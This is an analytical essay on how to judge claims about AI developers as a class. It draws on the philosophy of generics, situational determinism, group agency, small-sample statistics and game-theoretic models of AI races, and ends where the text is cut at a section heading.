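# Reasoning about the incentives and values of AI developers as a class

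## What a claim about all AI developers says

AI developers are organisations that train general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the well-known ones are companies. Those whose models are among the most capable are called frontier developers. Journalists, campaigners, politicians and the developers' own employees often talk about them as a class, saying, for example, that AI companies race each other, drop their safety promises and resist regulation. Such claims matter in practice because a legislator who thinks every developer will cut corners under pressure has reason to write a different law from a legislator who thinks most will but a few won't.

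People who make these claims usually explain them by incentives, values, or both. An incentive is a feature of an organisation's situation that makes one action benefit the organisation more than another, whatever its members believe. One source of incentives is competitive pressure, the expected loss of customers, staff, funding or technical lead to rivals. Another is regulatory pressure, the expected harm or benefit from laws, official demands and the threat of either. An organisational value is a priority that an organisation acts on consistently, even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

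In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had narrowed its pledge to delay dangerous models. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told the reporter that all of the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". He added that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case, because its people had always talked "such a big game about safety". His claim about all of the labs could mean at least four things.

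| Reading | What the remark then means | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | Developers tend to give way to incentives, and something about being an AI developer explains the tendency | A pattern across developers, with a mechanism that accounts for both the pattern and the exceptions | Exceptions too frequent or too arbitrary for the mechanism to explain |
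| Statistical | A stated share of developers, say more than half, give way | A count | A count that falls below the share |
| Universal | Every developer gives way | A check of every member of the class | One developer that does not |
| Necessity | No developer in that situation could do otherwise | Evidence that the alternatives would have ruined whoever chose them | One developer that does otherwise and survives |

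A necessity claim implies the matching universal claim, which in turn implies that the share is 100%. But a universal claim can be true when the matching necessity claim is false. For example, every developer might give way only because each happened to have a timid board that year.

Tegmark's "all" suggests the universal reading. "Succumb" suggests that he isn't claiming necessity, since people succumb to things they might have resisted. He also told Axios that the companies are at fault for the race because they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law and did not. Blaming them for this presupposes that they had a choice, which is compatible with a necessity claim only if developers had a choice some years ago and have none now.

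The same article contains what looks like a counterexample. Anthropic had refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department had stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. This refutes the universal reading if "succumb" means giving way at every important decision, but not if it means giving way at least once. Even then, a determined critic could reply that the refusal also followed an incentive, to win consumers' goodwill, since Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days that followed. A critic who picks the incentive after seeing the action can never be wrong. To make the claim testable, the critic has to name the pressure and its direction before looking at what the developer did.

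### Generic statements and the people who hear them

Most statements about AI developers have no "all" or "most" in them. Linguists call sentences such as "AI companies race" generics, which generalise about a kind without indicating how many of its members have the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the standard examples. "Tigers are striped" remains true when someone finds an albino tiger. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred carries it, but reject "books are paperbacks", although more than 80% of books are. "Books are usually paperbacks" is true, so the generic and the statistical claim have different meanings. According to *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, the share of exceptions to accepted generics ranges from 0% ("ants are insects") to 99% ("sharks attack people").

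Philosophers disagree about what makes a generic true, and their theories would set different tests for a claim about AI developers. The encyclopedia describes one family of accounts on which a generic holds if each member of the kind would have the property when things go normally for it. A developer that kept an expensive promise would then not be a counterexample if something unusual had protected it, such as a patron with no interest in returns. These accounts have trouble explaining why a generic like "sharks bite people" seems true, since a normal shark bites nobody.

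The linguist Ariel Cohen explains generics with probabilities instead. In his account, a generic can be true because a random member of the kind is more likely than not to have the property, or because it is more likely to have the property than a member of the alternative kinds. Supporting "AI developers break safety promises" in the comparative sense would require figures for, say, drug makers or airlines, which people who make the claim seldom supply. Cohen also requires the pattern to hold in every salient subdivision of the kind. Most bees are sterile, but "bees are sterile" is false because queens, an obvious subdivision, are fertile. The obvious subdivisions of AI developers include American and Chinese companies, and companies that do and don't publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that let others run and change a trained model. A tendency found in only one of these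 groups would not make a generic about AI developers true.

Cohen's conditions are useful rules for writers, but they don't describe well how people judge generics. The encyclopedia reports an experiment in which adults readily accepted generics about properties that only one subdivision of a group had. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers in several fields still disagree about what leads people to find a generic justified.

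In research papers, a generic can also be a claim about a group's average. Lemeire's *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* points out that the study behind the title "Americans overestimate social class mobility" compared the average American estimate with the true level, and did not examine how likely any particular American was to overestimate. "AI developers lobby against regulation" can likewise be true of their total or average effort, even if two rich companies do all the lobbying.

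This looseness can mislead listeners, who may infer that a generic covers more of a group than the speaker required to assert it. *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications* (Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, 2010) tested for this gap using invented animals, so that participants could not draw on prior knowledge. Some participants read a generic, such as "lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Their estimates averaged about 95%. Others were told the percentage (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and judged whether the generic was true. The researchers averaged the percentages at which each person answered "true" and got about 70%, which is the score of someone who accepts the generic at 50, 70 and 90 but rejects it at 10 and 30. Many participants accepted it at 10% or 30%.

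Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, repeated the experiment in four preregistered studies with 665 participants and extended it to invented groups of people. The gap was the same size for people as for animals. In a separate study, participants expected groups of people to vary more than animal species do, yet those who read generics about people still inferred that nearly every member fit the description. A reader's sense that companies differ may therefore do less than one would hope to prevent the same inference about companies, though no participant was judging companies.

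Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, raise a good objection to the 2010 figures, which is that averaging the percentages a person accepts does not give the lowest percentage they would accept. Someone judging "at least one lorch has purple feathers" would answer "true" at all five levels and score 50%, though the real threshold is close to zero. In their own experiments, the researchers asked participants for the minimum directly, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first, with 114 participants, the percentage people inferred from sentences with "most", "some", "usually" and "typically" was about ten points higher than the minimum they required. For the plain generic, the gap was not statistically significant. In the second, about dangerous properties, it was significant for every type of sentence. The effect is therefore probably smaller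 than the 2010 figures suggest. It also occurs with quantified sentences, so writing "most AI developers" instead of "AI developers" does not remove it.

Claims about AI developers tend to concern dangerous conduct. Cimpian and colleagues found that people accepted generics about dangerous properties more readily than generics about neutral ones, but later evidence for this effect is weaker. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) confirmed the effect in three preregistered experiments but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated its size. Reuter and colleagues saw no clear trend.

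Even an explicit "all" may not mean all. In *Do ducks lay eggs*, Khemlani and colleagues at Princeton found that many people judged "all ducks lay eggs" true despite knowing that male ducks lay none, though fewer than accepted "ducks lay eggs". Tegmark's "all of the labs" may well be an emphatic way of stating a tendency, in which case one well-behaved developer would not refute his claim. A writer can avoid this ambiguity by naming the companies, counting them and using the past tense, as in "five of these seven developers changed a published commitment between two dates". Such a claim is narrower but may be no less persuasive. In *Generics in science communication*, readers took generic conclusions to apply more widely than past-tense ones, but rated the past-tense ones as more credible.

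### Single-exit situations

Generics also suggest something about causes. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* describes them as conveying stable, essential qualities of a category, so "AI companies cut corners" sounds like a statement about the character of the people in charge. Tegmark instead attributed the behaviour to incentives, and so to the companies' situation. Philosophers of economics have worked out when that kind of explanation is strong enough to support a claim of necessity.

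A wheat farm that competes with thousands of other sellers cannot raise its price, because buyers would go elsewhere, and it cannot let its costs stay above the price for long, because it would go bankrupt. An observer who knows the price and the costs can predict the farm's output without meeting the farmer. Spiro Latsis called this way of explaining conduct situational determinism (*Situational determinism in economics*, 1972). Economists call a situation single-exit when only one course of action lets the organisation survive. Its beliefs, its procedures and its founder's convictions are then not needed to explain what it does. When several courses are compatible with survival, these factors matter, and one has to study how the organisation decides.

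Latsis wanted economists to do more of that second kind of study. According to Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, the behavioural programme Latsis favoured had not developed as he expected, and an evolutionary economics had absorbed most of its potential. Neves (2004), in *Situational analysis beyond 'single-exit' modelling*, objects that the single-exit approach comes from economists' preferences about method and does not take full account of how the world works. The objection is strongest when a modeller assumes the single exit to get a definite prediction and then treats the prediction as a discovery about firms.

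The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn gave the idea its most useful form in "Rational Choice and Social Theory" (1994). They argued that the successes of rational-choice theory, which explains actions as the best available means to an agent's ends, do not depend on psychology. Most philosophers had read it as a psychological theory, and a poor one, since people often settle for the first acceptable option and sometimes have inconsistent preferences. In Protevi's summary of the argument (*Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, 2016), the theory predicts the conduct of firms well, and it predicts the conduct of political parties far better than that of individual voters. Firms and parties compete for scarce resources, and those that stray too far from profit or from votes disappear. The pattern persists even if the individuals are replaced, because the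 environment selects for people whose motives fit it. A manager may aim at profit, at prestige or at the good of humanity, but under enough pressure the firm behaves as if it were maximising profit. Satz and Ferejohn therefore hold that the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

This turns a vague argument about AI developers into one that evidence can settle. Anyone who deduces a developer's conduct from its incentives has to show that the environment is so harsh that a developer acting otherwise would have lost something it could not do without, soon enough to matter. Peasants on the edge of starvation, another of the examples, avoid risk because one bad harvest can kill them. A company with several years of funding is not in that position when it considers delaying a release by a month, though it may be closer to it if the delay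 would cost it the next round of investment. Frontier developers are also few and watch one another, so their market is very unlike the market for wheat. Researchers use formal race models to study whether competition among a few rivals can still leave each with only one viable choice.

The dispute over military use is a small piece of evidence on this point. Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms, and within hours, Axios reported, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Both companies were still in business afterwards, so a developer could survive either choice, at least in the short run. Axios drew another lesson, that when one company refuses, a rival is likely to step in. This can also be true, because the department may have been bound to get a model from somebody even though no particular developer was bound to supply it. People who say that developers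 "have no choice" often mean that the outcome is inevitable in this way. That doesn't show that any individual developer could not have done otherwise, although it does affect how much good a refusal does.

Philosophers have raised two objections to explanation by incentives, and both limit what a claim about AI developers can explain. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, argues that such explanations can show why a pattern is resilient without showing why it arose. Competitive pressure might explain why safety promises would have weakened whoever was in charge, without explaining why a particular board weakened one on a particular day. *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 1* (2003) recounts Pettit's earlier argument that a causal explanation of an intentional action has to follow the way people actually deliberate. That seems right for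 a historian of one company, who would learn more from the minutes of the meeting than from the theory, but a regulator who wants to know what the next company will do has more use for knowing whether the pattern is resilient.

Satz and Ferejohn warn of the opposite mistake of inferring psychology from constrained behaviour. If every developer releases early because the alternative is ruin, the early releases don't show that developers are greedy or reckless. In a separate article defending rational-choice theory, Ferejohn and Satz allow that one mechanism may govern choices only in certain kinds of situation. A developer may have no choice about the price of its product but considerable freedom over whether to publish its safety tests. "Developers follow their incentives" may therefore hold for only some kinds of decision, and evidence from one kind does not automatically apply to another.

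### In what sense a company has values

When an organisation has more than one option, its priorities can affect what it does, and it becomes reasonable to ask what they are. Treating groups as agents is an old habit, though some readers will think that only people have priorities. Levi (1982) notes that Thomas Hobbes, despite being an individualist about human nature, described the powers and actions of a sovereign in terms that fitted a person, a parliament or a whole citizenry.

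*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, is the best-known modern defence of the idea that a group can be an agent. They define an agent as something that has a view of how things are, has aims, and acts on those aims in light of that view. A group can meet these conditions through its procedures, without a group mind separate from its members. They also show that a group's attitudes need not match those of most of its members. For example, a three-person board might agree to delay a model if the model is dangerous and delay would reduce the danger. One director believes both. The second thinks the model is dangerous but delay wouldn't help. The third thinks delay would reduce any danger, but that the model isn't dangerous. Most directors therefore think the model is dangerous, and most think delay would reduce the danger, but most vote against delay, so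 the board's majority opinions are inconsistent. To act coherently, the board needs a rule, for example that the votes on the two conditions decide the outcome. Under that rule, the company delays the model even though two of the three directors opposed delay.

A survey of employees' convictions is therefore weak evidence of what the company will do. Employees throughout a company may sincerely care about safety even though its procedures make the final decision depend on the sales forecast, and a company with indifferent employees may have a charter that forces caution. The company's conduct settles the matter. A developer's mission statement, published policies and chief executive's essays are statements of priority, useful chiefly because they give others a standard for checking its record. Tegmark singled out Anthropic because it had stated more and so had more to fall short of.

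Conduct can be ambiguous too. When an action serves both safety and profit, as when a developer fixes a fault that would have driven customers away, it is no evidence for either motive. Only decisions in which safety and profit conflict can distinguish the two motives, and the developer must have been able to foresee the cost when it decided. Anthropic's success in the App Store came after its refusal, but whether the refusal counts as costly depends on what its leaders could expect beforehand, which included the loss of a large customer. A single costly decision also does not meet the definition, which requires consistency.

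Incentives can also affect which values are common in an industry. If Satz and Ferejohn are right about selection, companies in a competitive industry will promote managers who sincerely believe that speed is good for the world, and will lose those who don't. An outsider who interviewed the remaining managers would find real convictions, but would be wrong to conclude that incentives had played no part.

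### What a small class can show

If someone defines the conduct, fixes the dates, checks every developer on the list and finds no exceptions, they have established a universal claim about those developers in that period. But speakers nearly always want the claim to cover the next developer or the next decision too. They are then using the list as a very small sample of what organisations in this position do.

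Let *p* be the chance that a developer in this position would be an exception. If developers act independently, the chance that *n* of them produce no exception at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For seven developers the bound is about 35%, and for sixteen it is about 17%. So even if all seven developers drop a promise, that is still compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with one developer in three being willing to keep it. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 independent developers with no exceptions, and the frontier has far fewer.

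The bound is the pessimistic end of the range, not a best guess. Someone who starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely will, after seeing *n* developers without an exception, put the chance that the next one is an exception at 1/(*n* + 2), which is 11% for seven developers and about 6% for sixteen. A clean record is therefore decent support for a tendency but poor support for the claim that no developer will ever be an exception.

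A single exception refutes the universal claim, and six cases out of seven is weaker evidence for the statistical claim than it looks. A fair coin gives six or more heads in seven tosses one time in sixteen, so by the same standard the record does not quite rule out that developers in this position are equally likely to go either way.

All of this assumed that AI developers are independent of one another, and they are not. People move between them, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They read one another's policies, borrow the wording and watch what rivals get away with. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this kind of resemblance. If the decisions of any two developers have correlation *r*, then *n* developers carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* at 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, seven developers are equivalent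 to 1.75 independent ones and sixteen to 1.9. The upper bound on the exception rate rises to around 80% in both cases, so more than doubling the list barely lowers it.

Developers may behave alike because they face the same market, as an explanation based on incentives predicts. They may also behave alike because one of them wrote a policy and the others copied it, or because the same few hundred people move among them. In those cases the uniformity reflects a shared culture, which could change even if the market didn't. Counting the companies that conform doesn't show which explanation is right. Better evidence comes from checking whether behavior differs at a developer whose staff came from elsewhere, at one under much weaker competitive pressure, or at the same developer before and after the pressure changed.

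A perfect record also provides almost no evidence for or against the necessity claim. Necessity concerns what would have happened to a developer that acted differently, and if none did, the record contains no such case. If ten companies all release early, it may be that waiting would have made them fail, or that it would only have meant a slightly worse quarter and they preferred not to. Separating these explanations requires examples of developers that acted differently and failed, or direct evidence about the alternatives, such as the terms of a loan or the departure of investors. A single developer that acted differently and survived is evidence against necessity, provided that enough time has passed. Selection can be slow, so someone who holds that defiance is fatal may fairly ask for a few years before conceding, but they should say beforehand how many.

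### Who counts as a developer

Each of these results depends on which organisations someone chose to list as AI developers. A list of frontier developers may have five names or ten, depending on how close to the best a model has to be. A list of every organisation that trains general-purpose models is much longer and includes universities, non-profit institutes and state-backed laboratories, many of which have no customers to lose. Exceptions to almost any commercial tendency are easy to find on the longer list. If one of seven frontier developers keeps a promise, the exception rate is 14%. Adding nine smaller organisations, four of which keep it, raises the rate to 31% even though no organisation has changed its behaviour.

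The narrow list has its own hidden bias. A frontier developer is by definition one whose models are among the most capable, so a developer that slowed down for safety would eventually fall behind and leave the class. "Every frontier developer races" is then nearly true by construction, because the class no longer includes those that stopped racing. The same thing can happen informally, when a speaker dismisses an awkward case as not really an AI company. One can avoid both problems by fixing the list as of an earlier date and following every developer on it, including those that later fell behind, merged or closed.

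A claim about AI developers also depends on which organisation counts as the developer. Google DeepMind trains models, but it belongs to Alphabet, which has a search business to protect and can absorb losses that would bankrupt a start-up. If Alphabet's board makes a decision, Alphabet's incentives matter, and an observer can infer less from the laboratory's stated priorities than from those of an independent company.

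## How competition could make developers behave alike

To derive a claim about all developers from their incentives, one has to describe the situation they share and work out which behavior would most benefit a developer in it. Economists and game theorists have done this for AI many times, and their results vary more than the phrase "race to the bottom" suggests.

### A race in which safety costs speed

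*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that most later work refers back to. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

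A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. With *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and with *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Values enter the model through enmity, which could stand for personal dislike, fear that the rival would misuse the technology, or profits that only the winner earns.

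Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest pursuer by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the pursuer can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the pursuer. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the pursuer. So the pursuer holds back as long as

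*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's own payoff from winning is *s*, so it wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. It therefore goes up to the pursuer's limit, or to complete safety if it gets there first:

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain only that, beyond this point, the second team's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk. The table shows the leader's safety for a few values.

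| Leader's lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1 (the teams hate losing to each other), 60% at 0.5, and zero at 0.2. In the 60% case, the leader's safety is 0.4. The pursuer could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2 to it. Standing back is also worth 0.2, because the pursuer has a 0.4 chance of avoiding disaster and values a safe loss at 0.5.

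So as long as one team has a lead, the teams' values strongly affect what happens, even though every team is competing as hard as it can. The amount of enmity stops mattering only when the lead is zero, because two equal teams that mind each other's success at all will keep cutting precautions to get ahead until none are left. This is the closest the model comes to a single-exit situation, but it's an odd one because disaster is then certain whoever wins, so a team that refused to drop its precautions would be no worse off.

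The model gives every team the same enmity, but the *e* in the formula is the pursuer's. If enmities differed, the leader's safety would depend on its lead and on how badly the team behind it wanted to win, and the leader's own goodwill would not help. This is another reason to heed Satz and Ferejohn's warning against inferring motives from constrained behaviour.

Adding teams increases the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, so the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as teams are added. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the figures are 50% and 80%. Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that information increases the danger. It does so because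 a team that knows its rival is just ahead also knows that a small cut in safety will be enough to win.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Teams choose once and cannot respond to what others do, and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, whatever the precaution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out the assumption that a disaster hits all firms equally, including those that played no part in it. Later models that change some of these assumptions produce different results.

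### Whether one developer's restraint reduces the danger

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers would race to deploy even if a catastrophe would harm all of them, however large the harm. In its model, the harm appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying first with waiting. Developers would then behave the same way however much their staff feared the technology.

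The cancelling works only if the chance of catastrophe stays about the same when a developer waits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a case in which waiting lowers that chance. Two firms decide at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither controls. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the leader pauses, safety research can catch up, which protects the leader's own future profits as well as its rival's.

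The firms' behaviour then depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard, defined as the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value it actually has. They ask when racing and pacing (advancing no faster than safety research) are equilibria, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its behaviour alone.

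- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.
- In between, both are.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The paper's example uses a hazard of 0.9, which lies between them. At that hazard, two firms with the same incentives will each race or hold back depending on which it expects the other to do. Even someone who knew their incentives perfectly could not deduce from them whether the firms will race.

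In the example, the leader could slow down to stay level with safety research, but its rival will race no matter what. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 times the leader's initial profits, and racing at once is worth 0.3448 times, so racing is better by only about 1.5%. Calling a race an equilibrium means only that each participant would do worse, by a little or a lot, if it chose otherwise. People often take the term to mean that the participants have no choice, but that would be true only if the loss were ruinous.

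Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. When firms can hide their internal models for a while before deploying them, a firm that stops pacing itself can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so pacing is harder to sustain. Information is useful in their model because firms can respond to it, which they could not do in a race where each firm chooses only once.

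*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects the speed and safety of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In the model, being first to AGI is enormously valuable, but building it unsafely might end in catastrophe. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

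There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. Asked why they would, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, "Because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out still suffers any catastrophe, so it may as well have a chance of winning. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but whether they make it safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

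In this model, a firm can sometimes gain by committing to go slower. If rivals believe the commitment, they have less need for speed and slow down too, and the lower risk of catastrophe can leave every firm better off. The commitment has to be convincing, because a firm that could quietly speed up again would be tempted to do so once its rivals slowed down. This undermines the argument that unilateral restraint is always foolish, at least for developers that can bind themselves.

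*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the speed and risk of a race between three laboratories. It covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses top human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period would last 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the same pace for all three, it would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopted the slower pace, the others would slow down only part of the way, and with different prizes for winning they might not slow down at all.

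Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, and uses them as illustrations rather than estimates. His model also does not predict that laboratories will race. It assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, and he calculates how strongly the contest for first place must reward speed to make that worthwhile. If the whole period took less than about 13 months, no reward would be strong enough. His breakdown of the causes is more useful. With a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest for first place accounts for about 65% of the extra danger from racing, and the rest arises because each laboratory counts only its own share of the harm. With a 25% chance, the contest accounts for 44%.

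### When competition pays for safety

In all of these models, a firm has to slow down to improve safety, and customers never notice the improvement. But customers do notice many kinds of safety. A company whose chatbot insults people or gives bad legal advice loses business, so it has a reason to fix the problem before a rival does.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this with a supply chain in which one provider trains a language model and several competing firms pay to build products on it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use chatbots to deal with customers. Accidents cost the agencies money, and both they and the provider can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole, because an agency with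 lower accident costs takes customers from the others. That agency gains, but the industry doesn't, since the customers only move from one firm to another.

In this model, the provider is the AI developer and the travel agencies are its customers. The provider may invest too little because it pays for the training while the agencies keep part of the benefit. Competition among the firms that use AI can therefore raise safety while the developer underinvests. The main model has only one provider, so it doesn't show what competition between developers would do. Tsoy also considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

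*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It expects fierce competition to produce considerable safety investment for many types of accident, partly because safety work is hard to separate from improving the product. But it argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The same competitive pressure can therefore make a frontier developer more careful about embarrassing answers and less careful about rare disasters.

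Competition can even make developers too slow to release their products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose between releasing a product now and testing it privately first. Early release wins a larger share of the market. It also reveals whether the technology is safe, and because AI systems resemble one another, a rival can learn from the result without taking the risk. When the advantage of being first is strong, both firms may release too early. When private testing is imprecise and the two technologies are very similar, each firm may prefer to let the other go first. In that case, only one firm or neither releases, even though their joint profits would be higher if both did.

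Competitors in the same situation behave alike when their best response is to copy each other, but in some situations it isn't. In the case where only one firm releases, the two firms have the same options and payoffs but act differently, because the best reply to a rival that experiments is to wait and watch. Firms also act differently in the pacing equilibrium described by Fudenberg and Koh, where a leader may pause while the firm behind it races to catch up.

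### An AI race in the laboratory

People don't always play games as theorists expect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants race in pairs. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the participant's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

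The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The findings that gave the paper its title come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest finding was that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the other player had just chosen it. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that means a 65% chance of choosing Unsafe.

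The effect of falling behind was smaller and less certain. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would move an even chance to 57%. This effect was just statistically significant in a regression that accounted for first-round choices (*p* = 0.048), but not in one that left them out (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The evidence that falling behind encourages Unsafe choices is therefore limited to cases where both players had just chosen Safe, and another experiment should be designed to test it.

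The experiment offers some support for the idea that rivals push each other toward worse behavior, but it leaves much about companies untested. Competition was equally strong in every group, so the experiment could not show whether more competitive pressure leads to more risk-taking. Participants also bore the risks they took, while critics of AI developers usually complain that other people would bear much of the harm. Each participant decided alone, whereas in a company engineers, lawyers, directors and investors all have some say and may restrain one another or encourage one another to take risks. A company also has to deal with the same customers, staff and officials after the race is over.

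Participants in the game who chose Unsafe in the first round, before seeing anything their opponent did, tended to choose it more often later, even though they had the same rules and starting position as everyone else. If people differ in a game this simple, incentives alone are unlikely to explain everything a company does.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that competition can also spread good practice. He described what he calls a race to the top in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A developer adopts a responsible practice, people who care about it prefer to work for that developer or buy from it, and rivals copy the practice to stop losing workers and customers. The first developer then loses its advantage and has to look for another practice.

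Amodei's main example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He said Anthropic invested in this before it had any commercial use, some recruits chose the company because of it, and he encouraged them to tell the other companies why. Interpretability teams then appeared elsewhere. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and rivals may have had other reasons for starting teams. The field also predates Anthropic, since Chris Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research, had worked on the same questions at Google and OpenAI.

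The Armstrong model can be adapted to show what the argument needs. Suppose that recruits and customers give back a fraction *k* of the speed that precautions cost. A team's score is then *c* − (1 − *k*)*s*, and the same steps as before give a leader's safety of

*s* = min(1, Δ/((1 − *k*)*e*)).

If *k* is one half, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 can maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same as if enmity had halved. With no lead, safety still falls to zero unless *k* reaches 1, when precautions no longer put a developer at a net disadvantage. So the race to the top can exist and still be too weak to protect safety in a close contest. Its strength will also vary with the practice, because recruits and customers can reward only what they can see. This favours published policies and well-behaved chatbots over, say, an expensive internal test that outsiders never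 hear about.

The main objection is that the strategy speeds up the race it is meant to improve. Rivals care what a developer does only if it is near the frontier, so it must build models as capable as theirs, and its revenue from those models pays for the next, more capable one. In the version of the Armstrong model where nobody knows any team's capability, adding a third team lowers everyone's safety by a third. In the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, additional competitors also push each firm towards speed.

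Anthropic's defenders can reply that those models add an identical competitor, while Anthropic claims to be a different kind. If its researchers would otherwise have worked for a rival, the race might have been just as fast without it and less careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve matters in some environments. UChicago Harris explains that a government project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. The reply has some merit, but a private company with investors has to show that it would stay cautious when caution was expensive, and a public project can promise that more easily. Amodei himself does not rely on example alone. In September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, he called for slowing frontier development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

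If the race to the top works, it also makes developers alike, because rivals copy the pioneer. A shared practice is therefore not evidence that competition has made developers worse. To judge its effect, one has to know whether the practice is more careful than what they did before, and which of them changed first.

### How different competing firms are in other industries

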